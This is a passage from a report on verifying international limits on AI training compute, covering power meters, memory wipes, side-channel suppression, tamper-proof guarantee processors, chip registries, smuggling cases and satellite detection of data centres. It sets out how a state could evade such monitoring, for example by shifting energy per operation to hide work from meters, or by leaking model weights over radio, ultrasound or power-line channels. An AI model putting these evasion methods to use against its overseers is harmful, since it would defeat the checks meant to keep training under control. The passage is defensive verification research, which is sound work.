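Random sampling keeps the number of checks low. According to Cankaya's figures, 3,000 checks without a failure give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. But if false records corresponded to an equal share of computing, 0.1% of China's estimated 2.7 million H100-equivalents, running for a year at 40% of full speed, could still do about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold. Bringing that down to roughly 10²⁵ FLOP would take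 about 10,000 checks.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room, and they look more practical for inference than for training. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips, in a fleet of 200,000, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed in a day, that would rule out more than 0.028% of requests being false. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance. But like other earlier proof systems, zkLLM doesn't reproduce the chips' exact rounding.

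This approach suits a model answering customers better than one in training. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a self-contained group, or pod, with modest traffic in and out. A large training run needs many pods to exchange enormous amounts of data at every step. The verifier can either draw its boundary around the entire cluster, and see nothing of what happens inside, or tap the much faster links between the pods. If it taps those links, the hashes could replace the fingerprints that Shavit's scheme gets from the chip. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the industry is moving towards suitable glass fibre, though some links still use copper. The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying whether splitters work reliably at such speeds.

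### Power meters and unexplained work

A hidden training run may send nothing through a tap until it finishes. To detect it earlier, the verifier needs an independent measure of how hard the chips are working. A power meter on the supply cable is an obvious choice, because every operation uses energy and the owner can't falsify the reading from inside a chip.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an owner could hide from a perfect meter. They start from a simple equation:

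P = rF + P₀

The machine draws power P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy used per operation, and P₀ is the power used by cooling, idling and other overheads. The verifier measures only P, but the owner can change r through the chip's voltage, the number format, the values it multiplies and where it stores them. The same reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

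The owner can exploit this by running the declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. The most it can hide is

((r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE₀) / r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the most and least that a declared operation could plausibly cost, r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation could cost, and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about the energy used on overheads. Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine's capacity, and each declared operation could cost between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy. Suppose a hidden operation costs at least 0.5 units, and ignore the overheads. The owner saves 0.4 units on each declared operation, enough for 0.8 of a hidden one. It can hide work equal to 40% of the machine's capacity.

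The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The owner can loosen this limit by using 8-bit integer operations for the hidden work, since an A100 can do them twice as fast as the 16-bit operations the owner might declare. Half a day of spare time can then fit as many operations as a full day at 16-bit.

In measurements on A100s, a meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This worst-case figure is deliberately pessimistic because it combines extremes from several measurements that may not occur together. But a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. Under the strictest extra conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 of capacity. The verifier could get closer to that lower limit by rerunning the declared work at the clock speed and voltage it observed,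 which narrows the range of energy the work could have used.

Even 0.059 is a lot on a large cluster. If the A100 result carried over to the 38,600 H100s in the earlier example, the owner could hide about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, or 7 × 10²⁵ a year.

The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place. An owner who skipped it and ran something else could produce a normal reading. The meter therefore has to be used with recomputation, which checks the declared work and shows how heavily it should have used the chips. The verifier can add up the computing, memory and data transfer that all the declared jobs required, compare the total with what the hardware could have done, and ask the owner about the difference. This comparison, which Cankaya calls resource accounting, is still being researched. Even honest owners may have trouble explaining the difference, because chips in a large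 training run rarely work at top speed.

Antennas, microphones and thermal cameras beside the racks could pick up other signs of activity. Kimpson and colleagues leave these to future work, and point out that most studies of such signals involve owners who aren't trying to hide anything. Meters are probably more useful for confirming that chips are off, since the verifier can see that a rack has no power without knowing how much energy an operation uses. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a verified shutdown as the fallback when monitoring leaves too much doubt.

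### Wiping the memory

A hidden training run has to keep its weights somewhere between steps. If the verifier can make the owner clear the chips' memory from time to time, the run loses its progress unless the owner has saved a copy elsewhere.

Cankaya would do this by sending the server random data until its memory and storage are full, then asking for randomly chosen pieces back. Random data can't be compressed, so a server that holds all of it has no room for a hidden model. Filling the fast memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. A 30-minute wipe of the fast memory every week would take up about 0.3% of the chips' time.

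The owner might keep the random data on another machine and fetch each piece when the verifier asks for it. The verifier can detect this by timing the answers. Reading a server's own main memory takes roughly 70 to 200 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another server takes one or two millionths. Precise equipment close to the server should be able to measure the difference, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated this over a data-centre network. The verifier could instead disconnect the server from the others during the wipe.

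The same kind of timed question, called a memory challenge, can be used without wiping the memory. The verifier asks for a random piece of the weights that the owner says are in memory. A slow answer suggests that the memory held something else.

Cankaya describes Amodo Design's first test of memory wiping as early work. Hidden storage is the obvious way around a wipe, so inspectors would have to open some servers and look for undeclared drives. It's also unclear how much data an owner could keep in the parts of a flash drive that ordinary commands can't erase.

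### Keeping hidden links slow

Wiping the memory achieves little if the owner can send the weights out first. The taps cover the official cables, but a hidden device could send data by radio, through the power supply or as vibrations in a water pipe. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes and proposes making them too slow to be useful, because blocking them completely would cost far more.

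The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets the maximum speed of any such link:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the speed in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. A power cable with a filter might still carry signals across a band of 10,000 hertz. If the signal were as strong as the noise, the cable could carry 10,000 bits a second. If the signal were 100 times as strong as the noise, the cable could carry about 66,600 bits a second. A group of eight racks has 64 such cables, which together could carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits a second.

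The verifier can narrow the bandwidth with filters, weaken the signal with metal enclosures, or add noise. Radio links have much more bandwidth and need more suppression. Limiting a link with a bandwidth of one billion hertz to 1,000 bits a second would require noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal.

A speed limit of a few thousand bits a second makes large models hard to move. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, is 560 billion bits, which would take about three and a half years to send at 5,000 bits a second. The last column below applies the same calculation to the speeds in the survey, most of which come from laboratory demonstrations over short distances.

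| Hidden route | Speed | Main defences | Time to send 70 billion one-byte weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 300,000 bits a second at very close range | Metal enclosure, jamming | 22 days |
| Ultrasound through air | 800,000 at 0.7 metres | Metal sheets between racks, jamming | 8 days |
| Vibration through steel | 17.4 million through 6 cm | Air gaps, soft mountings | 9 hours |
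| Power cable, using software alone | 1,000 | Filters, jamming | 18 years |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | Grounding, a tank where the water falls through air | Weeks |

Because the verifier controls the jammer, it can check for signals hidden in the jamming noise by briefly switching the jammer off or by subtracting the noise it knows it is sending. Inspectors can also look for parts that an AI server doesn't need, such as ultrasonic transmitters. The defences don't all have to work every time, because a covert adversary can't risk being caught even once.

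The three-and-a-half-year figure depends on favourable assumptions. If the limit applied to each pod separately, 50 pods could each leak a different part of the same model and finish in 26 days, provided that the owner could hide 50 transmitters and get the combined data out of the building. A link of 5,000 bits a second can also carry 378 megabytes in a week, which is enough for many of the small add-ons that fine-tuning can produce. The same link could carry 54 megabytes of a hidden model's answers a day, or roughly nine million words. Slow links therefore help enforce a limit on training large models much more than a rule about how people use them.

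MIRI estimated in May 2026 that the parts for these defences would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks worth $32 million, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value. The estimate comes from a three-week desk study, assumes mass production, and has not been tested with a prototype. Power filters are probably the largest expense, and their bulk price is uncertain because today's versions are mostly handmade. The estimate also excludes guards and inspections, and each inspection that takes ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Cankaya wrote both the survey and the overall design, so other engineers still need to check the conclusion that defence is cheap.

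### A guardian inside the enclosure

The main alternative is to put a trusted monitor beside the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this design FlexHEG. An AI chip and its memory share a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, and everything going in or out passes through that processor. It can therefore monitor instructions and data that never leave the server. It can also combine signed reports from thousands of chips into a single statement, for example that a model used less than an agreed number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

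The enclosure erases the secret keys inside if somebody tampers with it. Designers could also make it destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

FlexHEG can enforce rules as well as check them. The guarantee processor could block a training run from continuing past a limit, or require several governments to approve a large run before it starts. Governments could change the rules through firmware updates, which would need signatures from certain key states or a large majority of members. Updates would be due perhaps every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working. This deadline would make it hard for a country to leave the agreement quickly, though one with its own chip factories could gradually replace its stock with unrestricted chips. The deadline could also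 make the arrangement hard to accept, since a rival that can block updates might gain some control over a country's entire computer industry.

Both sides have to trust the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the factories that make them. Open designs and destructive testing of samples would help build that trust, but the record of warhead inspections is discouraging. Cankaya concludes that researchers should largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates trustworthy attestation on AI chips as still needing research and development before governments could rely on it.

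### Retrofits compared with new hardware

| | Taps, wipes and sensors | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Commercial taps exist, and researchers have tested some other parts | Needs new security hardware, though it can build on existing chip features |
| What both sides must trust | Simple optical parts and physical guarding | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and its supply chain |
| Assurance | Good for traffic on tapped cables, weaker for work that stays inside | Potentially much better for work inside the chip, if the hardware is sound |
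| Can it stop a prohibited run? | No, it only produces evidence | Yes, if the parties want it to |
| Time to deploy | Weeks or months is the aim | Probably several years |

"Weeks or months" is a design goal that nobody has tried to meet. The tests so far cover separate parts: recomputation of exact outputs, power measurements on A100s and Amodo Design's first memory wipe. Before a treaty could rely on the retrofits, a skilled team would need to try to run a secret job on a fully monitored cluster and get the results out.

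The two approaches also overlap. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes versions that owners could add to existing servers, one of which uses the network card as the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems could rely on locks, seals and cameras while engineers develop better enclosures. These options would be easier to deploy, but they would again rely on guards and on chips that one side designed.

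If an agreement had to start soon, taps would be the better choice for clusters that mainly serve customers, and FlexHEG could be added to later chips. For clusters that do large training runs, the verifier would also need taps on the fast internal links, and engineers know least about that kind of tap. Either system can monitor only the chips the owner has put inside the boundary, so the verifier still needs to know how many chips the state has.

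## Counting chips from factory to owner

Snapshots, re-runs and network taps all miss a training run on chips the verifier doesn't know about, so they depend on a list of AI chips that is complete or has gaps too small to matter.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. The chips come from very few factories, whereas hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include ways to detect illegal trade in chips.

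### What a registry would record

A chip registry would list every AI chip in the world with its identity, owner and location. Nobody runs one today.

The count would start at the factory. Factories make chips on silicon wafers, which are discs 30 centimetres across. Each wafer holds a few dozen large AI chips, many of which fail their tests. Inspectors would have to count the failed chips as well as the working ones, because a factory could otherwise report working chips as scrap and send them elsewhere.

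The chip next goes to a packaging plant, which mounts it beside its memory. The plant's count of chips received should match the factory's count of chips sent. Once the chip is packaged, the registry can record its serial number and the public key that matches the secret key inside it. From then on, both parties would report every handover, so a missing chip could be traced to the last party that admitted having it. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each chip until a monitored data centre installs it, and normally refusing transfers to anywhere else.

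Resale works the same way, with reports from both buyer and seller. Reports of destruction are easier to falsify. Suppose a state has 2.7 million registered H100s and honestly scraps 5% of them a year (an assumed rate), or 135,000 chips. It could also list 7,900 working chips as scrapped, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. To prevent this, the owner would have to hand over each dead chip, and an inspector would check its identity before destroying it.

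Inspectors would check at random whether registered chips are still where they should be. If the same state secretly moved 7,900 of its 2.7 million chips, an inspector would have to look for about 800 randomly chosen chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. Each check is much quicker than searching a chip for tampering, since the inspector only has to find the chip and confirm its identity. If clerical errors made one entry in 1,000 wrong, 800 checks would also turn up about one innocent mismatch, which the verifier would need to investigate.

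Chips sold before the registry begins are the biggest problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare them and that inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure the chips aren't removed. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. But a Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be confessing to having them, and its suppliers could face prosecution in the United States. A treaty would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a set date.

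Rapid growth in the world's computing power helps a little. If it keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, and the registry records every new chip from the factory onwards, about 62% of it would have a complete history after one year and 85% after two. The older chips would still exist, though, and there are enough of them for hundreds of prohibited training runs.

### The narrow points

A chip registry is conceivable because a few companies control the most important steps in the supply chain. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's account of it.

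| Product or step | Who controls it | What a verifier could count |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Machines sold, moved and serviced |
| Advanced processor chips | TSMC (Taiwan), which makes almost all of them | Wafers, working chips and scrap |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States) | Memory sold to each buyer |
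| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC, with no rival of similar scale | Finished AI chips |

Packaging is probably the best stage at which to count chips. Each chip passes through it once, and the processors and memory that go in limit how many finished chips can come out. The records of the processor maker, the memory maker and the packaging company would have to match, so a state would need to falsify all three to hide a large batch.

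After packaging, the chips go to server makers, resellers, cloud companies and their customers in dozens of countries. A registry could record every chip at the factory and still lose track of some at this stage.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the narrow points currently sufficient to keep new chips under control. In the worst case, governments could stop production. This judgement is purely technical and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those problems look severe. Most of the counting would happen in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, and all the companies in the table are based in the United States or in places that depend on it for security. Beijing would want its own inspectors in TSMC's plants, or at least records it could verify independently.

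Governments already use the narrow points to control who gets chips. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that TSMC was not allowed to supply. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, then set out further checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A rule of November 2026 goes further. If the designer of an advanced chip comes from China or certain other countries and lacks approved or authorised status, the factory must generally presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

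Such checks make it harder to order chips through a front company, but they only inform the US government about China's purchases, not the Chinese government about America's. Business Today reports that Pax Silica, a US-led group, also agreed in November to strengthen safeguards against the illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology. The group could one day share production counts, but China is unlikely to accept it as neutral because its members are partly trying to reduce their dependence on China.

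### Twenty million chips and a missing million

In a July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's estimates to make a rough version of the balance that a registry would have to draw up.

| | Chips | Share of production |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 million | 17% |
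| Left after further tracing, in the study's judgement | About 1 million | 5% |

The chips in the last row are among the 4.5 million in the two rows above it. The study assumes that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. This estimate is a judgement, not calculated. Without further tracing, up to 4.5 million could be unaccounted for.

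The unit is also ambiguous. The study refers to chips, while Epoch AI often counts in H100-equivalents. The difference matters little for the whole stock, since the two totals were about the same at the end of 2025, but it could matter a good deal for the missing million. Those chips could amount to anywhere from a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents, if most are older, to more than two million, if most are new.

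A bigger concern is that the missing million comes from subtracting one estimate from another. If Epoch AI has underestimated total production by 5%, well within its stated uncertainty, another million chips don't appear in the balance. The estimates for China differ by even more, from 1.12 million in this balance to ChinaTalk's 2.7 million H100-equivalents, although the higher figure includes computing power rented abroad.

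A verifier may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, to specific data centres. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so a verifier with treaty rights should do much better. A company such as Microsoft would presumably tell inspectors where its chips are.

The next table gives the training runs that missing chips could support, treating each as an H100 running at 40% of top speed.

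| Missing chips | Share of 20.2 million | Largest run in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 years |

The million chips are almost certainly not in one place. Many probably belong to universities, small cloud companies and other businesses that nobody has traced, and no single government could use them all. Koopmanschap and Barten present the million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours.

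Still, the table shows how accurate a registry has to be. To prevent a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, no state can have more than about 7,900 untracked H100s, which is 0.04% of world production up to the end of 2025. Public estimates are off by at least a hundred times that amount. Lower thresholds would require more precision, and one of the eight proposals would require monitoring any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Only tracking chips by serial number can be that accurate, because sales statistics are too imprecise.

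### How chips go missing now

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of chip tracking, since they try to keep the best chips out of China. The results are not encouraging. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, a range so wide that the true number is effectively unknown.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, and a case from November 2025 involved shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that one of the three people charged in March co-founded the server maker Supermicro. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per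 chip, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 H100s, or fewer if the price includes whole servers. One successful network at that scale could therefore supply a state with several times the 7,900 chips it needs.

The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight such networks in China, each with deals worth over $100 million, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rounds's bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines resulting from their information. This seems a sensible way to find out about resellers, because they employ people beyond the Chinese government's reach.

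The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows how slowly such cases move. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents visited its sites with Singaporean police. Singapore has also investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the criminal investigation as still open in November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Trump had by then authorised a crackdown on suspected diverters for the third time that year, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly held it up. Better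 chip tracking would not have prevented that delay, which Trump suggested may have come from Lutnick's wish to avoid a blow-up with China.

Megaspeed also rented computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, so chips don't have to cross a border for China to use them. The rule that took effect on 19 November is mainly about such rentals, and BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8 = 15,800, so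 the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, that many would take about a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rule has some elements of a registry. Chips stay under American control after delivery, so a data centre that later starts serving a large Chinese customer needs permission, and those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Data centres must check who owns their customers. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies' own purchases there are exempt if the supplier reports them every month. According to National Law Review, each report must include the buyer, destination, product, quantity and date. Its list doesn't mention serial numbers, so an inspector could use the reports to check how many chips a warehouse should hold, but not whether the chips there are the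 ones that were reported.

Export controls help a future registry by keeping chips in a few countries, which, as Scher and Thiergart point out, reduces the number of governments that have to take part in a treaty. But a ban also harms the registry by pushing buyers towards smugglers, whose sales leave no reliable records, whereas a legal sale comes with an invoice and an address. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a legal route by allowing case-by-case exports to China of the H200, a successor to the H100, but Nvidia has since stopped those sales.

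### The Chip Security Act and checks by signal delay

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require tracking of chips that American companies export. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Unnamed people quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that by early December the last of the lawmakers whose consent it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

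The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. This could be a location signal from the chip, a statement by the company, or an inspection at the customer's site. ZDNet Korea notes that the bill doesn't force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and that the Commerce Secretary can waive some requirements. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random or short-notice ones, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

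The industry's position on whether chip tracking is feasible has shifted. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives did not put this in writing. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits.

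A location check can use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. If the reply arrives after a time t, the chip can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a company has a licence to use a chip in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres, so it can't be in China, the nearest part of which is well over 1,500 kilometres away. It could, however, be in Singapore or on Sumatra. Replies to several servers in different places narrow the area. In glass fibre, signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is usually closer than the formula suggests.

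An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up. A chip in China therefore can't appear to be near Kuala Lumpur unless the owner has copied its secret key, in which case a cheap computer in Malaysia can answer for it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, and expect that chips would need better defences against tampering before anyone could rely on such checks.

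Slow replies are harder to interpret. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres, a range that includes most of China, and the delay may be due to a congested network. A chip with no outside connection doesn't reply at all, which is suspicious in a commercial data centre but normal in a military one. The verifier can require the owner to explain the missing reply or present the chip for inspection, but that again requires the inspectors that the signals were supposed to replace.

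The method suits export controls much better than a treaty. An exporter wants to know whether a chip has gone to the wrong country, whereas a treaty verifier may want to know whether a chip has moved from a declared data centre in Guizhou to an undeclared one 50 kilometres away. A move of 50 kilometres changes the round-trip time by at most half a millisecond in fibre, which ordinary network delays could hide. To detect such a move, the verifier would need its own servers close to the chips, on the territory of the state it is checking. The signals reveal only a chip's rough position, though, so a government might accept them at sites where it would not admit foreigners.

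The Act wouldn't help China check the United States either. It applies to chips that leave the country, and most of America's chips stay there.

### A state with its own factories

The discussion so far assumes that the monitored state has to buy its chips from someone else. But China makes some of its own, and outsiders can't find out how many by asking TSMC.

Public estimates of Huawei's AI chip output are sparse and soon out of date. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 chips in 2025, or 100,000 more than Kessler's maximum. Even if each were only half as fast as an H100, those extra 100,000 chips could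 complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months.

Outsiders can try to calculate an upper limit on chip production from what a factory needs. Production can't exceed the smallest of three numbers: the number of working chips its wafers yield, the number its memory supply can equip, and the number its packaging plants can finish.

For the first number, outsiders would start with the lithography machines. China can't buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, but it makes advanced chips with older deep-ultraviolet ones, which ASML still sells there. China will account for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year. Sales records show how many machines China bought, but not necessarily how they are used now. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), lawmakers behind the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, worry that Chinese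 companies buy machines for older factories and later use them to make more advanced chips.

Maintenance visits could reveal some of these moves, since ASML's engineers see where a machine is and how heavily the factory uses it. An early version of the MATCH Act would have banned such visits for restricted machines. The current version instead requires American permission for them, which is better for verifiers.

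Even a perfect count of machines and wafers would leave a large error in the chip count, because outsiders don't know the yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a year for AI chips and each wafer holds 60 of them. At a yield of 30% it makes 180,000 working chips, and at 40% it makes 240,000. A state that achieved 40% and reported 30% would have 60,000 chips to hide every year. If each chip had half the speed of an H100, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a little over three months. To remedy this, inspectors would have to count and destroy the rejects, which requires access to the factory.

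Memory gives a tighter limit, at least for now. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a country with a million stacks could equip at most 200,000 chips of that design. The three big producers are all in the United States or South Korea, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of this memory to China. But outsiders would also have to know how much China had stockpiled or smuggled in. The limit will disappear if Chinese companies learn to make enough of this memory themselves. The MATCH Act's supporters want to cut off some companies from foreign equipment, including ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker.

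Electricity use provides a partial check on the count. With cooling, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so 200,000 chips with similar needs would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Outsiders could compare the declared number of chips with the power that known data centres use. This would miss chips that a state kept in a warehouse until it needed them, and chips running in buildings that the outsiders had not found.

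Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track. They think secret factories for the most advanced chips aren't feasible now because they would be too large and complex to hide. That seems right, but the harder problem is persuading China to let foreigners count chips at its known factories. China built those factories to avoid depending on foreigners, and the United States is trying to cut off their supply of equipment. If China refused, outside estimates of its production could be wrong by tens of thousands of chips a year, and the verifier would have to look for the buildings where those chips were running.

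## Finding undeclared data centres

Chips missing from a registry still have to run in a building. Outsiders can probably recognise an undisguised building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. A state that works hard at concealment might hide a larger site, though this gets difficult at around 100,000 H100-equivalents. Public evidence is not enough to estimate how often concealment would succeed.

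### What to look for

A data centre uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Supplying the power and removing the heat takes large equipment, much of it outdoors. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how these sites look from above. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof. Nearby is a substation, which in the United States is typically a grey concrete lot full of transformers and steel frames. Emergency diesel generators stand in rows along the hall, and cooling towers have large round fans on top. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges instead.

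Construction is easier to follow by satellite than operation. A data centre normally takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and satellite images can show the land being cleared, the foundations laid, and the steel frame and roof added. Once the building is running, there may be little to see except parked cars. Images can also expose false statements. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. FAS found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion around August.

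Trade and financial records can also help reveal undeclared data centres. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* looking for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared data centres need, and having banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Front companies can disguise such purchases, and neither method helps much against a state that uses chips it already has or makes its own.

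Network traffic is a weaker clue because the heavy flow of data between chips during training stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the traffic in and out is modest, and that a state could avoid even that by disconnecting the site from outside networks.

### From chips to megawatts

The table converts chips into electricity, using Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of about one kilowatt per H100. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 chips slightly higher, at about 6 MW. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put 100,000 at about 150 MW, allowing for all the servers and network switches.| H100-equivalents | Power | Ordinary users with a similar load |
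|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse |
| 5,000 | 5–6 MW | About 5,500 American homes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A paper mill, a chemical plant or a large university campus |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | A large cryptocurrency mine (137 American ones average 75 MW) |

These figures depend a good deal on the chips. The largest AI data centre by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of power for its computing equipment, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 50%. With overheads included, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 100 to 130 MW with the Memphis chips and 250 to 315 MW with Huawei's.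 A Chinese site running domestic chips would therefore be considerably easier to find than an American site with the same computing power.

This advantage for the verifier won't last. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chips' computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If that continued for three years, a cluster with the same computing power as a 100 MW cluster today would need about 24 MW.

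### What works at each size

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten assessed which methods could find a site of a given size, and what access each method requires.

| Method | Access required | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to use the airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
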